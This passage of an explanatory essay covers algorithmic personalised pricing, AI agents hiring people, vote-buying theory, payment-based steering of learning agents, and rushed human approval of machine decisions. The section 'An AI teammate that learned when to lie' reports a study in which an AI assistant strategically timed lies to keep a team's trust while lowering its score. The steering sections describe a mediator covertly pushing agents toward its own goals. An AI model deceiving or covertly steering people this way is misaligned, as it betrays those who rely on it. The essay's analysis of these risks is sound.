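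In March and April 2026, Consumer Reports had 174 volunteers check prices for the same Uber and Lyft rides at almost the same time. On a route in Florida, one volunteer saw $94.96 and another saw $65.95. In Kansas City, 55 people saw 29 different prices for one Lyft ride. Consumer Reports first reported a median gap of about 50% between the highest and lowest groups of prices across 30 routes. It later lowered this figure to 42.4% and raised its estimate of the share of advertised discounts that were fake from about 11% to 12.4%.

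A third volunteer on the Florida route saw a fare of $65.95 "discounted" from $82.08, although 40 others saw almost exactly $65.95. Consumer Reports counts such cases as fake discounts. Uber objects that prices change within seconds, so a typical price for the route isn't the right comparison for any one request. It also says a crossed-out price with the words "Fares lower than usual" refers to past fares and isn't a discount. Lyft suggests that dozens of people checking a route at once may have raised the price.

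The companies' explanations account for the spread of prices better than for the clusters of nearly identical fares. Demand and driver supply do change quickly, and Consumer Reports didn't control for them. But if prices were changing constantly, it would be odd for 40 people to see the same fare within a few cents, and for one of them to be shown it as a large saving. The test is therefore fairly good evidence that some discounts were misleading, but it isn't evidence that personal data raised anyone's base fare, and Consumer Reports doesn't claim that it is.

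Researchers at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, cited by Consumer Reports, analyzed about 20 million American rides and found that the share of Uber rides with an advertised discount rose from 8.5% in 2023 to 11.67% in 2025. On Lyft, it rose from 1.9% to 21.25%. Some of these discounts are "flash" promotions, which combine a personal price with a deadline. In one test of an Uber ride near Phoenix, 13 of 18 people who checked the price in the same minute were offered a discount.

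Shoppers can see different prices for the same groceries without those prices being personalised. For Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), 437 shoppers in four cities put the same items into their baskets on the delivery app Instacart at the same time. Almost three-quarters of the items had more than one price. A carton of eggs from one shop in Washington had five, starting at $3.99. Instacart then stopped offering price tests to shops. According to Fortune (2025), Instacart said it had assigned the prices at random and had not used income, shopping history or other personal information. Even if that is right, a random test is the best way to learn how different customers react to prices, and a shop that kept the results with its customer records could use them to personalise prices later.

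Much of what people fear about personalised prices is possible but not documented. The FTC (2025) published early findings from a study of firms that sell pricing tools, including Mastercard and McKinsey. The firms whose documents it examined served at least 250 businesses. Their tools can track how far a shopper scrolls or whether they abandon a basket, and several firms said their products raise clients' revenue by 2% to 5%. The FTC's most striking examples are hypothetical. In one, a shop identifies a customer as a new parent and shows them more expensive baby thermometers. In another, a betting site detects the cursor moving to close the page and displays popular matches to keep the visitor. The staff didn't report that any client had done these things, and some of the firms denied that their tools set individual prices. As of August 2026, the agency hadn't released a full report, according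 to TechSpot.

Patents are similar evidence, though they show only that a company thought of a method, not that it uses it. Lyft has patented a score for how willing a customer is to pay more, and Uber has patented ways to draw conclusions from how someone walks, types or holds their phone.

The October 2026 inquiry may settle some of this because the FTC (2026) is questioning companies that set prices. It ordered Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart to describe the data and tools behind their prices and, for the ride and delivery companies, workers' pay. The order doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. *FTC probes data-driven pricing* reports that Instacart, Delta, JetBlue and Target have denied using personal data to set individual prices. An airline economist quoted in The Points Guy's *Are airlines actually using your personal data to set 'personalized'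 prices?* doubts that searching repeatedly makes fares rise. However, airlines do send passengers targeted prices for upgrades.

### AI agents that pay people

On RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own using software tools) can offer people money for tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 tasks publicly listed on 20 February. About a third had come through channels meant for software, but people can use those channels too, so the number that AI agents posted on their own is unknown.

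The median price was $25 per worker, and 37.5% of tasks paid less than $10. The tasks included deliveries and following social media accounts. They had room for 12,049 workers and attracted 50,953 applications, but seem to have filled only 295 places, or 2.4%. (The paper calls these 295 listings, but its other figures make sense only if they are places for workers.) Nine listings, mostly for social media activity, accounted for 194 of the filled places. Of 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 had no worker recorded. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for a task and sent proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid.

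Workers saw a description of the task but not its purpose. They also couldn't tell who was hiring them, because the site labelled almost every requester "human", including all those who used the software channels. A requester could therefore hide any purpose, from market research to fraud, and Mehta and Deshkumar found some abusive requests.

By the end of May, some requesters were labelled as agents or bots. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 tasks, at least 778 of them from RentAHuman, and found that 72 came from such requesters, under only 20 names. Three-quarters of these tasks asked for physical action, compared with 44.7% of tasks from requesters labelled human. Many of the 72 were research fieldwork. Across all 779 tasks, 30.9% asked workers to prove their identity, a burden the advertised price doesn't show. More than half of the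 tasks had already been cancelled.

These studies show what requesters asked for. They contain very little evidence that anyone did work for an AI agent, and none that agents adjusted pay for each worker. The advertised price was the same for everyone who saw it. An agent that negotiated privately with each applicant could tailor its offers, as a ride-hailing app can.

### Efficiency and the freedom to refuse

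Companies defend individual offers partly on grounds of efficiency, since lower prices can bring in people who would otherwise go without. Suppose a ride costs a company £4 to provide, and one customer would pay up to £10 and another up to £6. If the company has to set a single price, it makes the most profit by charging £10 and serving only the first customer, but with individual prices it can charge them £10 and £6 and serve both.

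But if the second customer would pay up to £8, the best single price is £8, and both customers travel at that price. Charging them £10 and £8 instead adds no rides and takes £2 more from the first customer. So the efficiency argument depends on how many new sales the discounts bring in. Even when they bring some in, a company that perfectly estimates what each customer would pay keeps the whole gain, because each customer pays what the ride is worth to them.

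Consumer Reports cites a 2017 study by two University of Chicago professors, which found that personalised prices could raise a company's profit by 55% and lower prices for more than 60% of customers. The lower prices are a point in favour of personalised pricing, but customers as a group could still pay more. For example, if 60 people pay £1 less and 40 pay £3 more, together they pay £60 more.

For drivers, the most likely gain is better matching, such as a last trip that ends near home. Better matching should reduce waiting. In the Oxford data, waiting increased after dynamic pricing was introduced, though other changes may have caused the increase.

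The other defence is that anyone may decline. Uber makes this point when it says that drivers see the pay first. How much the right to decline is worth depends on what comes next. A driver who wants to earn as much as possible should accept a trip if

w ≥ r × t

where *w* is the pay, *t* is how long the trip takes, and *r* is what the driver earns per hour on average, including waiting. At £16 an hour, which is about the average that Binns and colleagues found for 2020 to 2024, a 20-minute trip is worth taking at £5.33 or more, ignoring fuel. If more drivers join and waiting drags the average down to £12, the same trip is worth taking at £4. Drivers remain just as free to refuse, but it now makes sense for them to accept less. And waiting drivers cost Uber almost nothing, since it doesn't pay them for that time.

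Drivers also need to know *r* to use this rule, and frequent changes to pay and bonuses make *r* harder to estimate. If refusing offers reduced the number or quality of later ones, as some drivers suspect, each refusal would cost them even more.

Passengers can compare apps more easily, but Uber and Lyft together have about 95% of the market in the United States. Chet Mehta, a retired engineer in Texas, told Consumer Reports that he was switching more often to Waymo's driverless cars. Gretchen Forsyth, who is 75 and legally blind, lives in a suburb of Las Vegas and relies on Uber and Lyft for shopping and doctors' appointments. She feels "trapped" by the lack of other reliable transport.

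## Incentives and deadlines in group decisions

Drivers and shoppers answer each offer alone, but committees, boards and juries make many important choices. Economists have shown that a group can be easier to buy than one person, even though the buyer has to win over a majority.

### Buying a committee for 50p

Suppose the insured home is a flat, and a committee of five owners decides by majority whether to renew with the building's current insurer. A cheaper policy is available, so each owner loses £10 if the committee renews. Before the vote, the broker's assistant writes privately to each owner, promising £11 for a vote to renew if renewal would have failed without it, and 10p for any other vote to renew.

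Each owner can work out the best reply without knowing what the others will do.

| Other owners voting yes | Effect of this owner's vote | Owner's result from yes | Owner's result from no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | None, renewal fails | +£0.10 | £0 |
| 2 | Decides the matter | +£1 (£11 − £10) | £0 |
| 3 or 4 | None, renewal passes | −£9.90 | −£10 |

Voting yes is better in every row, so it is a dominant strategy, and all five owners vote yes. Renewal would still have passed if any one of them had voted no, so no vote is decisive and the broker pays each owner 10p. The owners lose £50 between them, and the broker spends 50p. If one owner had the sole right to decide, the broker would have had to offer that owner more than £10.

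The scheme comes from *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004), where a property developer uses it on three neighbours who jointly own a green space. It works because each voter has so little control over the result. An owner who expects renewal to pass or fail regardless of their vote may as well take the 10p. An owner might hesitate only if their vote were decisive, and in that case the £11 is enough to persuade them.

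The buyer's gain can be tiny compared with the harm. A broker that earned £1 from the renewal would still profit, while the owners would lose £50. A single owner with the same preferences would never accept such a bad bargain.

### What the scheme depends on

Dal Bó's result holds only if the voters believe the promises, the buyer can see how each person voted, and the voters can't make binding agreements with each other. In the published version (2007), Dal Bó calls the ability to reward decisive votes differently a key condition. Without these advantages, the buyer has to pay more, sometimes much more. The table applies Dal Bó's formulas to the five owners.

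| Change to the case | Approximate cost to the broker |
|---|---|
| None | £0.50 |
| The broker can pay only for a yes vote as such, or only for the result | £30 |
| Each owner also loses £1 by voting yes, for example through a bad conscience | £5 |
| Renewal needs all five votes | £50 |
| After hearing the offers, the owners can switch to unanimity if all five agree | £10 |
| After hearing the offers, any one owner can impose unanimity | £50 |

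The £30 fully compensates three owners, which is enough for a majority. A secret ballot has this effect because the broker can no longer tell who voted yes. Under unanimity, every yes vote is decisive, so the broker has to compensate every owner.

Talking doesn't help much by itself, because if the five owners promise each other to vote no, each still gains 10p by breaking the promise. Real neighbours might well refuse to break their word for 10p. The £1 row gives a rough idea of what that loyalty is worth. The price rises tenfold to £5, which is still half of what one owner acting alone would want.

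A binding agreement works much better. Suppose the owners sign a contract under which anyone who votes yes pays £2 to the others. Voting no is then best in every row of the first table. The broker can respond by paying each owner an extra £2, which brings the cost to about £10. If the penalty were £10, the cost would be about £50.

A deadline helps the buyer if it leaves the owners too little time to organise. Dal Bó's model doesn't include time, but both remedies that the owners could use after the offers arrive, a contract and a change to the voting rule, take time. Somebody has to suggest the idea, draft it and get the others to agree. If the offers arrive at six and the vote is at seven, the owners probably can't do any of this, though they still have plenty of time to read the offer and see that voting yes pays better. The deadline can therefore work without impairing anyone's reasoning,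 whereas haste may impair the reasoning of a customer who decides alone. Rules that the owners adopted earlier, such as a secret ballot or a minimum notice period before any vote, would still protect them.

A buyer may not need to mention decisive votes. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019), in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, found that the cheapest way to guarantee a proposal passes in their model is to publicly offer small bribes to a large majority. Each member accepts because the proposal looks certain to pass. If an owner would lose £10 from the proposal and sees a 1% chance of casting the decisive vote, voting yes costs that owner 10p on average, so a bribe of 11p is enough. In this model, larger committees and open voting make the purchase cheaper, while requiring a large majority from a diverse committee makes it more expensive.

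The evidence that anyone buys votes with such promises is much weaker than the theory. Dal Bó suggests these promises could help explain why American interest groups seem to gain so much from politics while spending so little. In one set of figures, the benefits averaged around 10,000 times the groups' political spending. But the groups might have received many of those benefits anyway, and the ratio doesn't show that any legislator ever heard such an offer.

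Cheap votes are easier to document in online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens. According to blocmates' *Arbitrum DAO Governance Faces Scrutiny Following Vote Delegation via LobbyFi* (2025), one user paid about $10,000 for the use of tokens worth $6.5 million in an election at Arbitrum, a cryptocurrency network. The votes helped a candidate win a committee seat that paid 66 ether, about $132,000 at the same exchange rate. The deal was a plain rental with no bonus for decisive votes, but the low price fits the idea that people sell their votes cheaply when those votes hardly matter to them.

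### Promises that cost nothing to keep

In *K-Implementation*, the game theorists Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) also study a more general form of the problem. They consider an outsider who can't change the rules of a game or force anyone to do anything, but whose promises to pay are reliable. They ask how much the outsider must actually spend to get a particular outcome, and call that amount *k*.

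In their example, two people each choose between a fast machine and a slow one. Someone alone on the fast machine gets 6, and someone alone on the slow one gets 4. If they share, each gets 3 on the fast machine or 2 on the slow one. The outsider wants them to choose different machines. It promises the first person 10 if both pick the fast machine, and the second person 10 if both pick the slow one.

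Whatever the other does, the first person now does best on the fast machine (13 rather than 4, or 6 rather than 2) and the second does best on the slow one (4 rather than 3, or 12 rather than 6). They therefore choose different machines, neither condition for payment is met, and the outsider pays nothing.

The minimum cost of an outcome *z* is

k(z) = Σ max [U(x, z₋) − U(z)]

For each person, U(z) is what they get in the target outcome, and U(x, z₋) is what they would get by switching to *x* while everyone else kept the same choice. The formula adds up each person's largest possible gain from switching alone. If nobody could gain this way, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, and a suitable set of promises can produce it for free.

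For the committee, the formula gives a cost of zero when all five owners vote yes, because no single owner can stop the renewal by switching, plus the 10p payments that Dal Bó adds to make yes strictly better. If exactly three vote yes, the formula gives £30, because each of them could save £10 by switching. So a unanimous yes was already an equilibrium before the broker wrote to anyone, but an unlikely one, because the owners had no reason to vote for something they all disliked.

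The outsider's promise works only if people believe it, so the outsider needs a reputation or some guarantee. In the owners' case, the broker would owe £33 if exactly three people voted yes. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out automatically, can hold the money so that voters needn't trust the outsider. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes an attack, devised by Andrew Miller, on online systems that ask many people whether a statement is true. These systems pay a reward P to those who vote with the majority. The attacker promises slightly more than P to anyone who votes for the false answer and ends up in the minority. Voting for the false answer then pays at least as much as voting for the true one if the false answer wins, and slightly more if it loses. So everyone votes for the false answer, it wins, and the attacker owes nothing.

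Trust seems to matter in practice. Kleros, an online arbitration service, ran a trial in which jurors judged submitted pictures. Some submitters promised jurors a share of the payout for a favourable vote, but these offers came with no guarantee of payment and won over few jurors.

Buterin also notes that Bitcoin's method of agreeing on transactions has the same weakness in theory but has survived, perhaps because enough participants behave altruistically. Voters could defend against the attack by splitting almost evenly, so that the true answer still wins and the minority collects the attacker's money. Buterin doubts that this would last, because each voter would rather be in the paid minority, and the false answer wins if too many join it.

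### Steering people or programs that learn

Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that people see at once which choice is best. Research on learning agents assumes only that, over many rounds, an agent does about as well on average as it would have done by always making the single choice that turned out best. Such an agent, which computer scientists call a no-regret learner, may be a trading program or, more loosely, a person who adjusts by trial and error.

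*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator who watches the agents and can add payments after each round. One example is a version of the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by going after a stag together, but each is safer hunting alone. Ordinary learning often leaves both hunting alone. Small payments to a hunter whose partner fails to turn up can make the joint hunt the better choice, and once both have learned to hunt together, the mediator rarely has to pay.

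However, Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough if the game goes on long enough. The average payment per round can still shrink towards zero, at a rate of about T^(−1/4) after T rounds in simple games. Leaving out constants that depend on the game, the average is 0.1 per round after 10,000 rounds, or 1,000 in total. After 100 million rounds, the average is 0.01 and the total is a million.

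*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) gives a method for a mediator that doesn't already know what the agents want to find out by offering payments and watching how their choices change. The method can recover only how much an agent prefers one option to another, but that is all the mediator needs to influence the choice. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many rounds.

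Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, combine the two tasks. Their mediator starts without knowing the agents' preferences and sees only how each round turns out. It learns the preferences, works out which equilibrium is best for itself, and steers the agents there. Average payments shrink toward zero at a rate of about T^(−1/8), where T is the number of rounds. By that rate alone, the average takes 100 million rounds to fall to a tenth of its initial value.

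Zhang and colleagues' mediator is meant to bring about better outcomes for the players, while Yorulmaz and Başar's uses much the same mathematics to maximise its own objective. A player can also make the payments. According to *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024), if the outcome with the highest total benefit is already an equilibrium, at least one player can gain by paying others to reach it, and total welfare rises too. *Playing Coopetitive Polymatrix Games with Small Manipulation Cost* (2021) has a less comforting example, a three-player model of social distancing in which one player maximises her own payoff by making only infinitesimal changes to the others' payoffs.

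All of these results are theorems about models. They prove that a strategy exists under stated assumptions, and they aren't observations of an AI system steering anybody. Some of the assumptions are hard for people to meet. Yorulmaz and Başar, for example, assume that each agent learns separately in each context the mediator sets up, and resumes exactly where it left off when that context returns. Software can do this easily, so the theorems are more likely to apply first to markets where programs bid or negotiate for their owners, who might never see the small payments that changed the programs' behaviour.

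### An AI teammate that learned when to lie

The closest experiment on human groups is in *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), where an AI assistant with a hidden objective manipulated how much a team trusted it. The experiment involved no bribes or deadlines.

The researchers put 75 university students into 25 teams of three, each with an AI assistant, and had them answer 25 rounds of trivia questions. In each round, the students first answered alone, then saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question, and divided "influence points" among themselves and the assistant. The team earned the points it had given to whoever was right, so learning whom to trust raised its score.

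For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. In the other fifteen, it tried to damage the team's score. The students would stop giving it points if it lied too often, so it had to tell the truth often enough to keep some influence. When it lied, it backed the answer of the student who had been most accurate so far, provided that answer was wrong. The other two students then saw their best teammate and the assistant apparently confirm each other.

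To choose its moments, the assistant used reinforcement learning with a model of how the students' trust would change. One version took its model from psychology and treated trust as a running record of successes and failures, with an average of

trust = (1 + aS) / (2 + aS + bF)

Here S and F are the numbers of right and wrong answers, and *a* and *b* set how strongly each affects trust. If both are 1, trust in an assistant with eight right answers and two wrong ones is 9/12, or 75%. Three more wrong answers lower it to 60%. The other version used a small neural network trained on data on how students allocated points. It used the previous five rounds to plan five rounds ahead.

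The neural network significantly lowered the average score of its 13 teams (p < 0.01). The psychological model's 12 teams also scored lower on average than before, but that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The network also predicted the students' allocations more accurately, although the abstract of the conference version of *Learning to Lie* describes the two models as close in accuracy.

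The students noticed that something was wrong, and under the neural network's attack they gave steadily fewer points to the assistant's answers. But they didn't learn to rely more on their best player or less on their worst. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that the students came to distrust the assistant only after it had done significant harm. Language models that allocated the points themselves, using the same histories and chat logs, also scored lower during the attacks.

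The main weakness is the lack of control groups. Musaffar and colleagues compared each team's last fifteen rounds with its first ten, but no team had an honest assistant throughout, so tiredness could have lowered the later scores a little. No team had an assistant that lied at random either, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from the timing of the lies and how much from having a less accurate teammate. The difference between the two attackers (p < 0.05) is some evidence that strategy mattered.

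The attack also required feedback after each round on who had been right. A trivia game provides this at once, whereas a hospital team may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was correct. Musaffar and colleagues think such limits make the attack largely ineffective in real settings. Slow feedback would hamper the attacker, but it would also keep the team from noticing the lies. Research on groups is still at an early stage. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against people who make decisions with AI, lists group settings as an area for future work, including attacks that exploit consensus or differences in what members know.

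### Approving a machine's output at speed

In many institutions, a machine proposes a decision and a person approves it. If cases arrive faster than anyone can check them, approval becomes a formality. Individuals rely more on AI advice when they are short of time, and an institution can add to the pressure to approve through quotas and superiors who expect agreement.

The Patriot air defence system is an early military case. In March 2003 an American battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. More time might have saved the aircraft, but the inquiry also blamed overly broad criteria for recognising missiles and a probable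 fault in the jet's identification equipment.

The facts about Lavender, an Israeli military system, are much more disputed. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the news site Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine every target independently. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the army's records of how long analysts spent on each name.

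Civilian offices have similar problems. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months using a program that flagged mismatches between tests and diagnoses. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in all, compared with 50,000 hours at ten minutes per claim. Cigna replied that the program was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it sped up payment. The company also said the program didn't deny anyone care because the reviews took place after treatment, but these points don't explain what a doctor could check in 1.2 seconds.

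From 2014, job centres in Poland used computer-generated profiles to decide what help unemployed people could get. Staff could overrule a profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital-rights group, found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Critics blamed this partly on lack of time. The low rate alone is weak evidence that staff were too rushed to check, since they would also leave good profiles unchanged. To tell the two explanations apart, an institution could insert profiles with known errors and count how many its staff catch.

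People set the workloads and time limits in these cases, so the cases don't show a machine using time pressure to influence decisions. But the people affected may wrongly believe that a person has considered their case. The arrangement also gives power to whoever controls the queue. A manager who doubles the number of cases per hour makes the machine's proposals more decisive without changing the rules on human approval.

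### Races and closing windows

Claims that a rival is about to win a race, or that a chance to act will soon disappear, can also put a public body under time pressure. Suppose a government could approve a large AI programme now or spend six months studying it. The study has a 30% chance of revealing a mistake that would cause a loss of 100, so it is worth 30 on average. If a rival is about to pull ahead, the delay causes a loss of 200. The government should skip the study if it thinks the race claim is more than 15% likely to be true, since 0.15 × 200 = 30. Someone who wants quick approval therefore only has to convince the government that the claim is more than 15% likely, and describing a larger loss from delay lowers that threshold.

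The claim may be right. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI far beyond human ability could arrive within the decade and that the United States and its allies must build it before China does. On this argument, moving fast now gives a country a comfortable lead, which lets it slow down later and make its systems safe. A legislature that insisted on its usual pace could lose that lead.

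Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), warned that talk of a race is dangerous even if no race is under way. It can encourage governments and companies to cut corners on safety, make cooperation harder, and start the race it describes. A shop's false countdown stays false however many customers believe it, but a false claim about a race can come true if two governments each believe that the other is racing.

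The "missile gap" shows how wrong a claim that a rival is pulling ahead can be. Around 1960, American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was gaining a lead in long-range missiles, and intelligence analysts predicted that it would have well over a hundred launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961, a new estimate put the number at 10 to 25. The United States still built about a thousand Minuteman missiles, though the supposed gap was only one of the reasons.

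A claim that a race is under way can put a public body under real time pressure, but that pressure is little evidence that the claim is true. Officials can ask what will become impossible after the deadline and who would lose if the decision came three months later. Often only part of a decision is urgent. A government that fears losing access to computer chips can order them now and finish its study before setting rules for their use.

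## When this influence is wrong

A customer watching a countdown, a driver with a few seconds to accept a trip and a flat owner offered 10p for a vote can all say no. Companies cite that freedom when they defend such offers. Anyone who thinks these offers wrong the people who receive them has to explain why the freedom to refuse doesn't make the offers acceptable.

### The defence from voluntariness

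An incentive can look like an ordinary bargain. Garvey (2011), in *Strings Attached*, reviews a book of the same name by the American political theorist Ruth Grant, and starts from this sceptical view. Both sides are content with the trade, and whoever gets the offer can take it or leave it. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The person could have refused the offer.
2. They accepted because it was better for them than no offer.
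3. An offer does not wrong someone who freely accepts it and is better off with it than without it.
4. So the offer did not wrong them.

The argument is fairly convincing for the tailored discount. The customer who has missed two payments can turn down the £40 off, and £440 is better than £480. A critic therefore has to dispute the principle that a beneficial offer can't wrong the person who accepts it. Suppose customers without money worries got £60 off because the system predicted they would shop around. The customer with missed payments would still gain from the offer, but could reasonably complain about getting a smaller discount for being easier to keep. The principle doesn't account for that complaint, because it depends only on whether the offer makes that customer better off.

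The invented deadline is much harder to defend. The customer accepts within 20 minutes because they think they will otherwise lose the £480 price. That price would still be available later, so they aren't choosing between their real options.

Comparing the offer with no offer also leaves out the effect of the deadline. A buyer who accepts an expiring offer may do far better than with nothing, but on average would have done better still if the offer had stayed open. The buyer can therefore object to the deadline even if the product was good. A seller who enforces a real deadline can reply that nobody has a right to an open offer, but a seller who invents one can't, because the offer was open all along.

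Leaving out alternatives raises a different problem. Someone who renews for £480 without learning of a similar policy at £430 is still better off than with no insurance. They could have refused to renew, but they couldn't choose a policy the assistant hadn't listed. Whether this wrongs them depends on what the broker owes them. A shop needn't mention its rivals' prices, but a broker who offers to find suitable cover has a duty to look for it, and must do far more than leave the customer better off than uninsured.

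### Grant's three standards

Grant argues in *Ethics and Incentives* (2006) that incentives are a form of power, like coercion and persuasion, because some people use them to get others to do what they want. In Grant's view, incentives seem harmless only because people think of them as trade, where the sole question is whether both sides agreed. Grant instead judges an incentive by its purpose, whether the response to it is voluntary, and how it affects the character of the people involved.

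In the Russell Sage Foundation's *An Interview with Ruth Grant*, Grant discusses paying a poor person a large sum to take part in research. Hardly anyone would worry about coercion if the research were a questionnaire. If it were invasive and painful, the first question would be whether the researcher should run it on people at all. Grant says that having a choice isn't enough, since a mouse in a maze can also choose between left and right.

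Grant defines "incentive" more narrowly than everyday usage does, according to a review from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank. It means an extra benefit designed to get someone to make a choice they probably wouldn't otherwise make, and it excludes the natural results of an action and deserved pay. The £40 discount and a driver's £50 bonus for completing 40 trips count as incentives, but the ordinary £480 price and the driver's pay for a trip do not. This definition leaves out much of what AI systems adjust, but one can still apply the three standards to pay and fines.

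Grant illustrates the standard of purpose with plea bargains. Courts exist to find the truth and do justice, but when a defendant pleads guilty to a lesser charge, no court weighs the evidence. Either a guilty person gets off lightly or an innocent one accepts punishment to avoid risking a worse one. The insurer's £30 commission similarly gives the broker, whose job is to find a suitable policy, a reason to recommend renewal whether or not it suits the customer. The £40 discount has a more ordinary purpose, since customers expect an insurer to want to keep them. The invented deadline serves only to stop the customer from comparing policies, a purpose that is hard to defend.

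On voluntariness, Garvey reports that Grant borrows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between merely having a choice and being able to explain the choice by one's own ideas and purposes. A customer who takes the £40 can explain the choice easily, because the policy is cheaper. A customer who hurried because of the invented deadline can give only a false explanation. The £30 is a less obvious failure, because the customer would say they took the assistant's advice but would not know what the advice was worth to the broker.

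The standard of character counts against incentives that get people to do something they are strongly averse to, particularly on principle. The Cato Institute's review describes a study in which researchers offered children with intellectual disabilities a place in a better care facility if their parents let the researchers infect them with hepatitis. The offer made the parents' hopes for their children conflict with their duty to protect them. The broker's £30 is a far milder case of paying someone to neglect a duty. The £40 discount seems harmless by comparison, although an insurer that rewards only customers who threaten to leave encourages other customers to make the same threat.

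The late fines that Chinese delivery platforms used to charge do badly on all three criteria. Delivering meals on time is a legitimate purpose, but punishing riders for slow kitchens is not. Riders had agreed to the work but found orders from slow kitchens hard to refuse, and the fines gave them a regular reason to break traffic laws. Even if every rider had accepted these terms, the pedestrians and drivers around them had not, so a defence based on the riders' consent doesn't cover the risk to other people.

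Grant's standards don't always settle whether an incentive is ethical. The Cato Institute's reviewer notes that Grant applies them at length to loans from the International Monetary Fund, which require governments to change their policies, and reaches no clear answer. Grant then asks whether the loans work, and the reviewer wonders why failure would make an incentive unethical. Garvey asks whether respect for persons, good consequences and good character, which come from three rival moral theories, can fit together in one account. Grant accepts that values in this area are messy and offers no rule of thumb. People who agree on what to ask about the £40 discount can still weigh the answers differently.

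### When a fine becomes a price

The standard of character assumes that incentives can change why people act as well as what they do. The best-known evidence is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. When parents arrived late, a teacher had to stay behind with the child. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres began charging 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late. For comparison, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Twelve weeks later, the centres dropped the fine.

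| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine ended | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini begin with a different explanation. The contract hadn't said what would happen to parents who were often late, so they may have feared something serious, such as losing the child's place, and then learned from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst they could expect. Both explanations fit the continued lateness after the fine ended, but only the one about guilt concerns motives, so the study is weaker evidence on character than it first seems.

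The economist Ariel Rubinstein, quoted by Econlib, also criticised the result, complaining that behavioural economists accept "sexy" findings like this one too easily. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment with some changes Rubinstein had suggested, including letting him ring the managers to check. Lateness rose again in the centres with the fine, and rose further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before. But when other researchers described a similar day care to people in an online survey, the fine made respondents less inclined to be late, and the effect faded once the fine was gone. The survey doesn't refute the field studies, because imagining a tired teacher is different from facing one. Still, the finding rests mainly on two experiments by the same pair of researchers.

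If the finding holds, incentives are harder to test safely than they look, because withdrawing one may not undo its effect. The Haifa parents didn't go back to their earlier behavior after the fee was removed. If a company lets an AI system try a late fee on some customers for a month, those customers may not go back to how they were either, even if the company expects them to.

Grant claims more broadly that incentives can insult people by implying that they wouldn't act for a better reason. Garvey mentions research cited by Grant in which cash made women about half as likely to give blood. The Cato Institute's reviewer replies that people who work for wages can still want to do a good job. Both can be true, since a payment may insult a blood donor but not a delivery rider.

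### How large rewards affect what people learn

Critics of large payments also worry that money stops people from seeing an offer's drawbacks. Ambuehl (2024), in *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, offered 671 American students either $3 or $30 to eat whole insects. Before deciding, most of them chose between a video on reasons to eat insects and one on reasons not to. Among those offered $3, 81.2% chose the encouraging video, compared with 88.7% of those offered $30.

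The videos may also have changed decisions. The higher payment raised acceptance by 33 percentage points among students who could choose a video and by 23 points among those who couldn't, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

Ambuehl then checked whether the students had chosen badly. After deciding, they had to look at, touch and smell the insects, then name the lowest sum for which they would eat them. A student who had agreed to $30 but now wanted $45 had made a mistake worth $15. About a fifth of the choices at $3 were mistakes, compared with just under a tenth at $30. So the larger payment biased what students learned, but fewer of them regretted their choice, mainly because $30 is enough to compensate for a lot of disgust.

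A second experiment offered 406 people €20 to €80 to risk losing €100. Participants could consult a bold adviser, who tended to recommend accepting, or a cautious one, who tended to recommend refusing. Higher pay led more of them to consult the bold adviser. Mistakes were common, but they didn't vary much with the pay.

Ambuehl shows that even a perfectly rational person would lean towards encouraging sources as pay rises. Someone who accepts €20 and then loses the €100 is €80 worse off, while someone who refuses when no loss was coming misses only €20. If the pay is €80, the first mistake leaves them €20 worse off and the second misses €80, so it makes sense to consult the adviser who never advises against a good deal.

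These results weaken the case for capping rewards, at least for choices of this size. They apply less to the renewal, because Ambuehl's participants knew which way each source leaned and the person paying them had no stake in their answer. The renewal customer gets both the discount and the information from the same assistant, with no cautious adviser to turn to. If £40 makes them keener to hear good things about the policy, the broker profits from supplying those things. This is a reason to separate the reward from the advice, whatever the size of the reward.

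### Autonomy

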